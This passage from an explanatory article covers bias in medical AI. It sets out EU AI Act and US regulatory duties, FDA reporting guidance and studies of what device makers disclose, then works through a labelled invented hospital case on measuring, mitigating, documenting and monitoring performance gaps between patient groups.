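3. Only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data, and the developer documents their access.
4. No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
5. The developer deletes the data after correcting the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
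6. The developer records why it needed these data and why other data would not have worked.

The original Act gave this permission to developers of high-risk systems. The amendment extended it to hospitals and others that use such systems, and to developers and users of all other AI. Article 4a doesn't oblige them to look for bias in this way. It already applies, so developers can use it to prepare for their later duties.

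The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Commission had proposed allowing the processing where it was "necessary", but the Council and Parliament insisted on "strictly necessary". There is a good case for the permission, since nobody could have found the extra-care tool's racial bias without knowing patients' race. But officials could also misuse a record of people's ethnicity created to protect them. The Dutch childcare scandal shows why migrants in particular might worry about this.

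The conditions may also get in the way of useful checks. The fourth appears to stop a hospital that relies on Article 4a from giving patients' ethnicity to outside researchers, though outsiders discovered the problem with the extra-care tool. The fifth makes repeated checks harder, because a developer who deleted the data after correcting one bias would have to collect them again to detect another. In Amsterdam, developers corrected a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the live pilot then revealed one against Dutch applicants. The first condition is probably easier to meet than it looks, because synthetic patients can't show how often a system misses disease in real ones.

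### Later dates, and what they mean for medical devices

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and access to benefits, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to Cuatrecasas, the Commission had wanted the duties to start only after it confirmed that the standards were available, but Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

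AI medical devices that need approval from an outside certification body belong to the second group, so their makers have until August 2028. Parliament wanted to move all regulated products to a part of the law where most of the Act's duties don't apply directly. The final law did this only for machinery, so Article 10 will still cover medical devices.

That could change before 2028, so device makers can't yet be sure which bias duties they will face. The European Parliament and Council told the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where it will limit the Act's duties because product law already gives equal or better protection. The duties it may limit include Article 10 and the technical file. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed, in a revision of the medical device rules, to move medical devices to the same part of the Act as machinery.

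Older systems are also exempt until their design changes significantly. For example, a company that lawfully sells the first unit of a device in July 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. For other systems, the exemption would continue even if a model became biased because a hospital's patients had changed, since its design would be the same.

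### The European standard on bias

A company that follows harmonised standards, which are technical documents the EU formally recognises, is legally presumed to meet the Act's requirements. Following them is voluntary. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, reports that the EU recognised the first of these standards, on quality management, in October 2026. The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft and opened for public comment the same month.

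*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from the German standards body DIN, describes the draft standard as covering bias in data and bias from design choices, including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Read literally, this makes unwanted bias depend on what the developer and the user have said they don't want. If a sepsis model's specification mentioned sex and race but not age, the standard might not treat the many missed cases among young patients as unwanted bias, although Article 10 would still apply.

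Napolitano argues that companies will keep considerable power over what counts as fair. That seems right, but a standard can't remove all of this discretion. The same standard has to cover cancer detection and CV screening, where different measures make sense, and it can't make conflicting measures compatible. It could still require companies to state which groups they compared, which measure they chose and what gap they accepted.

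*Standardised bias?* questions whether standards bodies have the legitimacy to settle matters of fundamental rights. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two European bodies in charge, adopted a temporary procedure that lets an AI standard skip the final vote if the public consultation goes well, in which case any comments are considered only for the next version. If they use this procedure for the bias standard, an objection raised this autumn may not affect the first edition. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, asks the Commission to make the process more open.

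### What the FDA asks device makers to report

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medical device can go on sale. The FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) recommends what companies should submit about devices that use AI. It isn't binding, and even a final version would only make recommendations, which companies could meet in other ways. In October 2026 the agency still listed finalising it as a priority for the year ahead.

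The draft recommends that companies test a device on patients from hospitals that did not supply the training data, and suggests using at least three sites in different parts of the country. It also recommends that companies explain how they established the correct answer for each patient and how uncertain that answer is. This would help a reviewer notice, for example, that doctors had labelled the images by eye.

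Companies should then report results separately by sex, age, race and ethnicity, and by type of disease, hospital and equipment. If a company claims that its device works well for a particular group, it needs enough patients from that group to support the claim statistically. Otherwise, it needs only "reasonable numbers" of patients. A company that lacks demographic data should explain why the data are missing, why the test is still adequate and how the company has controlled the risk.

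An appendix gives the example of an invented device that screens for "Disease X" using recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The test includes 25,000 patients, 20% of whom have the disease. Overall sensitivity is 84% and positive predictive value is 55%. The table gives some of the subgroup results.

| Group | Share of patients | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
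| White | 75.5% | 85.3% | 57.3% |
| Black or African American | 13.6% | 82.9% | 54.4% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.3% | 81.6% | 54.8% |
| Under 40 | 10% | 84.9% | 55.0% |
| Over 79 | 19% | 82.1% | 52.7% |

The example doesn't report results by sex, although the draft recommends doing so and half of the patients are women. It also sets no minimum performance for any group. The hypothetical device passes if its overall sensitivity is clearly above 75% and its overall positive predictive value is clearly above 50%, so it could perform much worse for one small group and still pass.

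Results for small groups also need confidence intervals. The draft calls for them but can't include them because its data are invented. Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders make up 0.3% of the patients, or 75 people. If 20% of them, or 15 patients, are ill, a device that caught 13 would have a measured sensitivity of 87%, but its true sensitivity for the group could plausibly be from about 62% to 96%.

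The appendix also contains an example of a model card, a short summary of what a model is for, how well it works and where it may fail. Model cards are optional. The example card gives only the overall results, and the subgroup tables are in the longer document that contains it. Its only warning about a specific group is that just 10% of the patients were under 40, so the device's performance for them may not be fully known. A doctor who read only the card would not learn that sensitivity was lowest among American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

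In August 2026 the FDA published a separate paper on devices that use generative AI. The draft's approach is harder to apply to these devices, because a model that writes free text has no single sensitivity to report for each group.

### What American hospitals must look for

Hospitals have their own binding duty under 45 CFR 92.210, a US federal health regulation. It bars hospitals, clinics, insurers and others that receive federal health funding from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through the tools they use to support decisions about patient care. Nearly every American hospital receives such funding. The rule covers AI as well as simple formulas and paper flowcharts.

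Since May 2025 these organisations have also had to make "reasonable efforts" to do two things:

1. find out which of their tools use one of these traits as an input
2. reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they find.

The health department said that what is reasonable depends partly on an organisation's size and resources. It would also consider whether staff used the tool as its developer intended, whether the developer had warned of possible discrimination, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating its tools. A large teaching hospital might have to compare a tool's errors between groups, while a small rural clinic might only have to read the developer's documents and follow up on warnings.

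Hospitals search for tools by their inputs, such as race, age and sex, so they can miss biased ones. A hospital would easily find a kidney equation with a multiplier for Black patients. The extra-care tool did not use race, so a hospital would have found it only because it used age and sex. This search would not find a chest X-ray model that uses only the image, even if the model missed more disease in Black patients. The general ban on discrimination still covers such a model, but the hospital has no specific duty to look for the problem. The rule also does not require a hospital to remove race from a tool or to publish what it finds.

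In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider regulation, but only to the extent that they treated gender identity discrimination as sex discrimination. The duties to search for tools and reduce risk still apply to race, age, disability and the other listed traits.

### Model cards in health record software

Hospitals need information from a tool's developer to evaluate it well. Since January 2025, a federal rule has required companies that supply a predictive model with their certified health record software to let users see 31 items of information about the model, together often called a model card. Certification is formally voluntary, but the main suppliers all seek it because hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts to their federal payments.

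The items include the model's purpose, its inputs, the patients in its training data, and how the developer tried to make the outputs fair and reduce bias. They also include measures of validity and fairness from the developer's own tests and from outside data. But the developer can mark some items as unavailable, such as results from outside data that nobody has collected. The rule would cover a sepsis score that Epic supplies with its record system, but not a model that a hospital builds for itself. The rule requires disclosure, so a company can report a large gap between groups and still keep its certificate.

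In December 2025 the health department's technology policy office proposed removing the model-card requirement as part of a broad reduction in certification rules. Companies would no longer have to prepare the cards. But hospitals would lose a source of information they need to meet their own duty under section 92.210, and would have to negotiate for that information in their contracts. A large hospital group can probably insist on this more easily than a small clinic.

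### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The federal government has also become less willing to act against rules that look neutral but have discriminatory effects. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing such "disparate impact" claims, and that December the Justice Department removed them from its regulations on race discrimination in federally funded programmes. This matters a lot in health care because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals can't bring disparate-impact claims under the law behind those regulations. Biased models are usually built without intent to discriminate, so a patient harmed by one has few legal routes left. Employees are better protected because Congress wrote disparate impact into the main federal law on job discrimination, so they can still sue. Some state and local rules go further. California applies its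 employment discrimination rules to automated decisions and requires employers to keep the records for four years, Illinois bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and New York City requires audits of hiring tools. California also forbids health insurers to use AI that discriminates, directly or indirectly, when they decide whether care is medically necessary.

### What device makers disclose

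The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for each device it allows on the market. These summaries are often the only evidence a hospital or patient can see. Several research teams have counted how many contain information about age, sex and race.

Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) read the summaries of 692 devices for *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*. Only 3.6% of the summaries gave the test patients' race or ethnicity, and 18.4%, about 127, gave their ages. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined 691 devices and found no demographic information for 660. The two teams evidently applied different criteria, since Lin and colleagues found demographic information of any kind for only 31 devices. On either count, a hospital can't tell from most summaries whether the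 test patients resembled its own.

Describing the patients is also easier than reporting how well the device worked for each group. Windecker and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, looked for both kinds of information in the records of 903 devices. They found clinical performance studies for 505. Of these, 145 (16% of all 903 devices) provided data specific to sex and 117 (13%) addressed age groups.

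These counts don't measure how much testing companies did, because a company may give the FDA results that never appear in the public summary. Nearly all the devices also reached the market before the 2025 draft, so the counts can't show whether the draft has changed anything. A hospital that wants to know how a device performs for older women or Black patients will usually have to ask the manufacturer or test the device on its own patients.

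## Choosing and documenting a mitigation for a given use

A hospital that tests a tool on its own patients will probably find some gap between groups. It then has to decide whether the gap matters, what to do about it and what to write down. One sensible order is:

1. State the decision the tool affects, and who suffers from each kind of error.
2. Choose the groups to compare.
3. Choose a measure and the largest acceptable gap.
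4. Find the cause of any larger gap.
5. Pick a mitigation that fits the cause.
6. Check whether the mitigation does new harm.
7. Record the gap that remains and who accepted it.
8. Decide what will trigger a review after release.

The hospital should choose its measure of bias before anyone sees the results by group. Otherwise staff can pick a measure that makes the tool look good, and the COMPAS dispute suggests that they will often find one.

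This example and its numbers are invented. A hospital takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year, and its radiologists read them in order of arrival, usually about a day later. About 1,000 of these X-rays show an urgent problem, such as a collapsed lung. The hospital is considering a tool that flags X-rays with possible signs of an urgent problem and moves them to the front of the queue, where a radiologist reads them within an hour.

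### Who suffers from each error

A radiologist eventually reads every image, so a patient the tool misses is diagnosed a day late. That delay could be fatal for someone with a collapsed lung. A false alarm does the flagged patient little harm, but it makes everybody else wait a little longer. If the tool flagged half the images, the flagged patients would hardly be seen sooner than they were without it. The hospital therefore cares most about sensitivity, within a limit on the number of flags.

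*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) applies the same exercise to three kinds of hospital model. For sepsis alerts, it also chooses the rate of missed cases, at a fixed rate of alarms, because delayed treatment can be fatal. False alarms matter more for a model that predicts death in hospital, because they can lead doctors to talk to a family too early about limiting treatment. A gap in false positive rates could therefore do serious harm.

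### Which groups to compare

Discrimination law provides an obvious list of groups to compare, and most researchers largely keep to it. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 studies of fairness in medical AI. Of these, 90% considered demographic groups, 14% considered groups based on medical condition, and 5% considered groups based on equipment or hospital. None considered disability, although discrimination law covers it.

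The same team asked patients, clinicians and developers at Stanford which groups might fare badly under three planned tools, and they named 11. One tool predicted whether the next blood test would be stable enough to skip, and a clinician worried about patients on dialysis, whose results fluctuate. Another read heart tracings, and a developer pointed out that a pattern suggesting disease in most people can be normal in young Black athletes. These are informed suspicions, since nobody had yet measured the tools' errors in those groups, but an auditor working from a list of legally protected groups would not have thought to test most of the 11.

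*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "contextualised groups of interest" for groups with a known or suspected link to worse outcomes in the tool's intended use. In the invented case, the hospital starts with sex, age and ethnicity. Its radiographers add patients who are too ill to stand and are X-rayed in bed with a portable machine. A radiologist adds patients with pacemakers, which show up on the image.

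Groups also overlap, so a tool can work well on average for women and for older people but fail older women. But two sexes, four age bands, five ethnic groups and two kinds of image make 80 combinations, so the hospital's 1,000 urgent cases would average only 12.5 in each. It is better to choose a few combinations in advance and give a reason for each. The hospital chooses age combined with type of image, because older patients are more often too ill to stand.

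### Searching for groups that nobody has named

An algorithm can also look for groups that a model serves badly. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, October 2026) tested this approach on a model that detects an enlarged heart, using 223,228 chest X-rays from Stanford. A general-purpose image model turned each X-ray into a list of numbers describing its appearance. A clustering algorithm then sorted the X-rays into 15 groups, using these numbers and the heart model's scores. The team compared each group with the recorded facts about its patients to see what those patients had in common.

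| | Groups from patient and image records | Groups the algorithm found |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% to 94% | 61% to 92% |
| Sensitivity | 39% to 60% | 10% to 98% |
| Ranking of ill above well (AUC) | 82% to 88% | 67% to 89% |

The discovered groups differ much more, partly because the algorithm used the heart model's own scores to form them. A group of high-scoring images will almost by definition have high sensitivity and many false alarms, and the group with 98% sensitivity had a specificity of only 2%.

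The descriptions of the groups can also mislead. Heavy men were over-represented in the group with 10% sensitivity, and Bissoto and colleagues suggest that doctors could assess such patients without relying on the model. Yet sensitivity was 47% among all patients with a body mass index above 40, the same as in the full dataset, and 48% among all men. A hospital that excluded heavy men from the tool might be acting on the wrong trait.

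The search was most useful for suggesting problems to investigate. In one of the worst groups, the researchers noticed many pacemakers, which the dataset's records didn't list. They retrained the model with GroupDRO to do better on that group, and accuracy on pacemaker images (averaged over ill and well patients) rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so chance could explain the gain. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) warns that estimates for small discovered groups can be unstable, and recommends checking how the pattern changes when the smallest groups are left out.

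*Fairness Beyond Demographics* (Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used clusters of similar-looking images for training instead of auditing, partly because combining demographic attributes can split patients into tiny groups. It tested six existing methods on skin photographs and mammograms. With five of them, training on the clusters gave smaller gaps between demographic groups than training on the demographic groups, but with the sixth it gave a larger gap. Training on the clusters required no demographic data, but checking whether the gaps had narrowed still required it.

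### How many patients a test needs

For a group with n ill patients and a sensitivity of s, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) / n).

At a sensitivity of 80%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points with 50 ill patients and about 3.5 with 500. Only ill patients count towards this sample size, so if 5% of images show an urgent problem, a group needs 10,000 images to supply 500 urgent cases.

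Comparing two groups takes even more patients, because both figures are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between sensitivities of 80% and 85%, a hospital needs about 900 ill patients in each group. Few hospitals have that many from a minority group, so a hospital may have to pool several years of data or work with other hospitals. The formula is also unreliable for very small groups. In simulations of a related measure, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found that standard confidence intervals were very inaccurate in the smallest groups and more accurate from about 200 patients.

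Roy and colleagues point out that a test may find no gap because none exists, because it looked at the wrong features, or because the group was too small, and that the output looks the same in each case. Finding no gap may therefore be weak evidence that none exists. Testing many groups raises the risk of finding a gap that isn't real. If a hospital runs 20 independent comparisons and no real gaps exist, it has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level.

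### Setting the measure and the acceptable gap

The invented hospital's AI committee includes two patients. Before seeing results by group, it sets three limits:

- The tool must catch at least 80% of urgent cases in every group.
- Sensitivity may differ by at most 5 points between groups.
- The tool may flag at most 12% of images, because the radiologists can't read more than that within an hour.

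The first limit guards against levelling down, and the third keeps the first from being met by flagging everybody. The committee rejects equal flag rates because urgent problems appear on 8% of bedside images and 4% of standing ones.

The committee chooses 5 points by working out how many patients a gap would affect, because no formula gives the number. About 300 of the urgent cases each year are patients aged 75 or over, so with a gap of 5 points, about 15 more of them would wait a day than if the tool worked as well for them as for younger patients. The committee would prefer no gap, but it doubts that it could measure one smaller than 5 points.

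### Finding the cause

The hospital then runs the tool on last year's images, without showing its flags to the radiologists.

| | Urgent cases | Caught with one threshold | Caught with a lower threshold for bedside images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | 700 | 590 (84%) | 620 (89%) |
| 75 and over | 300 | 230 (77%) | 260 (87%) |
| Standing images | 600 | 540 (90%) | 540 (90%) |
| Bedside images | 400 | 280 (70%) | 340 (85%) |
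| Everyone | 1,000 | 820 (82%) | 880 (88%) |

With one threshold, the tool fails both the minimum and the limit on gaps for older patients. Splitting the cases by both age and image type shows that it catches 90% of urgent cases on standing images and 70% on bedside images, whatever the patient's age. It does worse for older patients because two thirds of their urgent cases were on bedside images, compared with two sevenths of younger patients' urgent cases. The developer confirms that the training data contained few bedside images.

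Real models have a similar weakness. Bissoto and colleagues tested a heart model that detected 59% of cases on images taken from back to front, the usual method for a standing patient, but 46% on images taken from front to back, as portable machines do.

Automatic tools for finding the cause of a gap need the same scepticism as other tests. Roy and colleagues built one to tell whether a gap came from a model's use of stand-ins for group membership or from faulty labels. On simulated patients, it was right in all 144 controlled cases. When they gave it the wrong list of stand-ins, it missed all 48 cases in which the model caused the gap, and gave no warning.

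### Matching the mitigation to the cause

The table pairs common causes of a gap with a mitigation that fits and one that doesn't.

| Cause | A mitigation that fits | One that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples of a group | Collect more and retrain | Recalibrate the scores, which leaves the ranking as poor as before |
| A faulty instrument | Replace it or take a second measurement | Collect more readings from the same instrument |
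| The wrong target | Choose another target | Equalise predictions of the old target |
| Scores too low for one kind of patient | Recalibrate, or use a separate threshold | Replace an instrument that works properly |
| An object in the image that misleads the model | Retrain on images with and without the object | Collect more images in which the object and the disease occur together |
| Staff who dismiss correct alerts for one group | Change how alerts reach them | Retrain the model |

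When nobody can find the cause of the bias, a hospital can still protect patients by having a doctor assess the affected group without the tool. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, a 2025 ethics framework, also mentions restricting a model to the groups for which its outcomes are acceptable.

In the invented case, the best repair is to retrain the tool on more bedside images, which the developer says will take a year. Until then, the hospital lowers the threshold for bedside images. This only partly addresses the problem, because it catches more urgent cases without making the tool better at telling them from the rest. But the hospital can do this without knowing a patient's age or race, because the X-ray machine records how staff took the image. There is some evidence that separate thresholds narrow gaps reliably. In Roy and colleagues' simulations, separate thresholds reduced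 the gap in error rates in all 48 test runs, while recalibrating each group's scores reduced it in only 19.

Lowering the threshold for everyone aged 75 or over would have been a mistake, because older patients with standing images didn't need it and sensitivity would have stayed at 70% for younger patients with bedside images.

### Checking for new harms

The lower threshold catches an additional 60 urgent cases a year and raises 460 more false alarms. Total flags rise from 1,770 to 2,290, or 11.5% of images, just under the limit. On bedside images, the share of correct flags falls from 55% to 33%. Radiologists may start to treat those flags as less urgent, which would undo part of the benefit. The hospital therefore decides to track how quickly radiologists open flagged images of each type.

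The hospital also repeats the comparison for its other groups, since a change that helps one can harm another. Only the gap for patients with pacemakers is above 5 points. The tool flagged 40 of their 50 urgent cases (80%), compared with 88% for everyone else. With so few cases, chance could explain the gap, and the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. As a precaution, the committee asks a radiographer to look at every unflagged image that shows a pacemaker on the day it arrives.

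### A sample record

The hospital's record of the invented case might look like this.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Use | Moves chest X-rays with signs of an urgent problem to the front of the queue. Radiologists read every image. |
| Most serious error | An urgent case stays in the ordinary queue for about a day. |
| Groups compared | Sex, age, ethnicity, bedside or standing image, pacemaker, and age combined with type of image |
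| Limits | At least 80% sensitivity in every group, gaps of at most 5 points, flags on at most 12% of images. The committee set these before seeing results by group. |
| Gaps found | 77% sensitivity at 75 and over, 84% under 75; 70% on bedside images, 90% on standing images |
| Cause | Few bedside images in the training data |
| Mitigation | Lower threshold for bedside images until the developer supplies a retrained tool. A radiographer looks at unflagged images with pacemakers on the day they arrive. |
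| Rejected options | *Lower threshold for patients aged 75 and over*: doesn't help younger patients with bedside images. *Higher threshold for standing images*: narrows the gap only by missing more patients. *One threshold until retraining*: leaves 60 more urgent cases a year in the ordinary queue. |
| Remaining gaps | 85% on bedside images, 90% on standing images. The true gap could be from about 1 to 9 points. 80% for patients with pacemakers, 88% for everyone else, which is over the 5-point limit. |
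| Still uncertain | Patients with pacemakers (40 of 50 caught) and Black patients (51 of 60 caught) |
| Who accepted the remaining risk | The medical director, on the committee's advice. One patient member voted against because of the uncertainty about pacemakers. |
| Next review | After six months, or earlier if one of the listed triggers occurs |

Documenting the rejected options is useful because a new manager who notices the age gap next year might otherwise introduce the age threshold that the committee has already ruled out. The dissenting vote is also useful because it shows the next committee where to look first.

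### What the main record formats cover

The hospital can use existing formats for parts of the record, although none covers all of it. *Datasheets for Datasets* proposes a datasheet in which the people who collect a dataset explain why they created it, whom it includes, how they gathered and labelled it, and which uses they recommend. A datasheet for the training images would have shown the shortage of bedside X-rays before the hospital ran a test.

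The STANDING Together recommendations (Alderman et al.) adapt this idea to health data. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to them. Some of the 29 recommendations are for people who create datasets, and cover the data's origins and limitations. The others are for people who use the data to build or test a tool, and cover how to find and reduce bias that could widen health inequalities. Developers who can't meet a requirement should explain why and treat the unmet requirement as a possible source of harm.

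Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 that model cards should report a model's performance for relevant groups and combinations of groups. TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item checklist from 2024 for researchers publishing studies of medical prediction models. They should describe any known health inequalities between groups, explain what they did about fairness and why, and report performance for key subgroups with confidence intervals.

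Two voluntary standards cover both the process of addressing bias and its documentation, though neither specifies how large a gap a hospital should accept. ISO/IEC TS 12791, published in 2024, describes techniques for treating unwanted bias at each stage of a system's life. It applies to models that sort cases or predict numbers. IEEE 7003, from an international association of engineers, calls for developers to keep a "bias profile", a running record of whom the system affects, which biases they considered and what they decided.

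### Review after release

Patients, equipment and staff change, so the hospital needs to decide in advance what will reopen the question. In the invented case, it reviews the tool if:

- sensitivity over the past six months falls below 80% in any group with at least 100 urgent cases
- flags exceed 12% of images in any month
- the hospital buys a new X-ray machine, or the developer updates the tool
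- staff report a serious delay for a patient whom the tool missed.

The hospital measures sensitivity over six months because monthly figures would trigger too many false warnings. It sees about 33 urgent cases a month on bedside images. If the true sensitivity stayed at 85%, chance alone would push the monthly figure below 80% about one month in five, and staff would soon ignore the warning. Over six months and 200 cases, the figure would fall below 80% by chance only about 2% of the time. However, a sudden fault could take months to show up in the figures, so new machines and updates trigger a review even if the figures have not fallen.

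More sophisticated alarms don't necessarily solve this problem. Roy and colleagues tested a standard method that raises an alarm when small deviations add up over time and cross a limit. Whether it raised false alarms or missed real changes depended mostly on which simulated group of patients it monitored. A hospital therefore can't safely copy another hospital's alarm settings.

This hospital has an advantage in monitoring because a radiologist reads every image, which reveals the urgent cases the tool missed. Such monitoring seems rare. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* found only a handful of studies that checked models in use by race, sex or income. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a systematic review from June 2026, found no study that evaluated or reduced bias after the development phase. One reason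 may be that nobody is responsible for monitoring. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, another 2026 review, recommends that hospitals name the people who approve thresholds, interpret remaining gaps and respond when performance changes.

### What happened at a real hospital

UC Davis Health in California went through a process like this for a model that predicts who will need emergency or unplanned hospital care in the next year. Care managers use the scores to decide whom to contact and offer support. Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, describe how a team of clinicians, data specialists and equity experts met over two years, asked patients for their views, and tested the model on 114,311 people. These are the results for unplanned hospital stays at the threshold the hospital used:

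| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian American and Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 39% | 51% | 35% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 34% | 25% | 21% |

The two measures support different remedies. Flagged Black patients were hospitalized more often than flagged white patients, and the model understated Black patients' risk relative to white patients'. Both findings support a lower threshold for Black patients. But the model already flagged a larger share of the Black patients who needed care than of any other group in the table, and a lower threshold would widen that gap.

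The hospital kept its single threshold, partly because staff couldn't contact more people, and instead changed how staff worked. Staff called patients at different times of the month because some patients had said they couldn't always answer the phone. Staff were also trained to collect data from patients with memory problems, whose records often had gaps. The team reports the model's performance to a hospital-wide oversight committee.

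Gupta and colleagues conclude that the process improved fairness in how the hospital used the model. They may be right, but the paper's main results include no before-and-after comparison, so it is hard to tell whether more Hispanic or Asian American patients got help. The test also left out 22% of patients because data such as race or address were missing, though the team found no substantive differences between them and the rest. The team estimates that a part-time statistician can do the analysis, so the process was at least affordable.

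### Whether records change what people do

A sceptic would say that all this only produces paperwork, which staff fill in and nobody reads, and that the tool goes live as planned. Some evidence supports this view. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) analysed ten real model cards, along with guidelines and earlier studies, and found that developers write mostly about what their models can do and how reliable they are, and tend to overlook fairness. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) tested prompts for better model cards in a laboratory experiment, because too few developers used model cards for a long-term study of the prompts in practice.

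A completed form can also give a false impression that a model has been checked for bias. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* tried out a checklist on published models that predict hospital readmission. The reviewers read the papers but did not test the models, so they could identify likely sources of bias but not how large the gaps between groups were.

The best evidence that documents can help comes from Karen Boyd, whose *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020) examines how engineers notice ethical problems in training data. In an experiment published in 2021, Boyd asked 23 engineers to think aloud while working with a deliberately problematic dataset, and gave 11 of them a datasheet for it. Those with the datasheet raised ethical problems earlier and more often. The experiment was small, and it doesn't show that engineers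 who notice problems build fairer models.

Records probably matter more when someone can stop a project because of them. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (2026) describes a process at Duke University's health system in which models have to pass several checkpoints during development and use. The process covered 52 models at the time of publication. The invented hospital's record can also delay a tool because it sets numerical limits that the tool can fail, unlike a statement such as "we considered fairness throughout". The tool failed two of these limits in the first test.

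### Who should choose the measure

The developer knows the model best, but it doesn't know how many flags a particular hospital's radiologists can handle, and it has a commercial interest in choosing a measure that its product passes. Radiologists know the workload, but it is patients who bear the risk of a missed collapsed lung. Patients may also see problems that the staff miss. For example, a patient at Stanford worried that a readmission tool would work less well for people from outside Stanford's system.

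However, patients can't decide the matter among themselves. Those who volunteer for a committee may differ from those the tool serves worst, and two members can't represent every group. People also disagree about fairness. Mahamadou and colleagues cite research that found that preferences among fairness measures differed across China, France, Japan and the United States.

It is reasonable for the developer to report results under several measures, and for a committee of patients and staff to recommend one of them and a minimum level of performance. A senior person at the hospital should then make the final choice and sign the record, because a committee can't easily answer to a patient who was harmed. If a patient member objects, as one did in the invented case, the hospital can still go ahead, but it has to explain why in a document the patient members can read.
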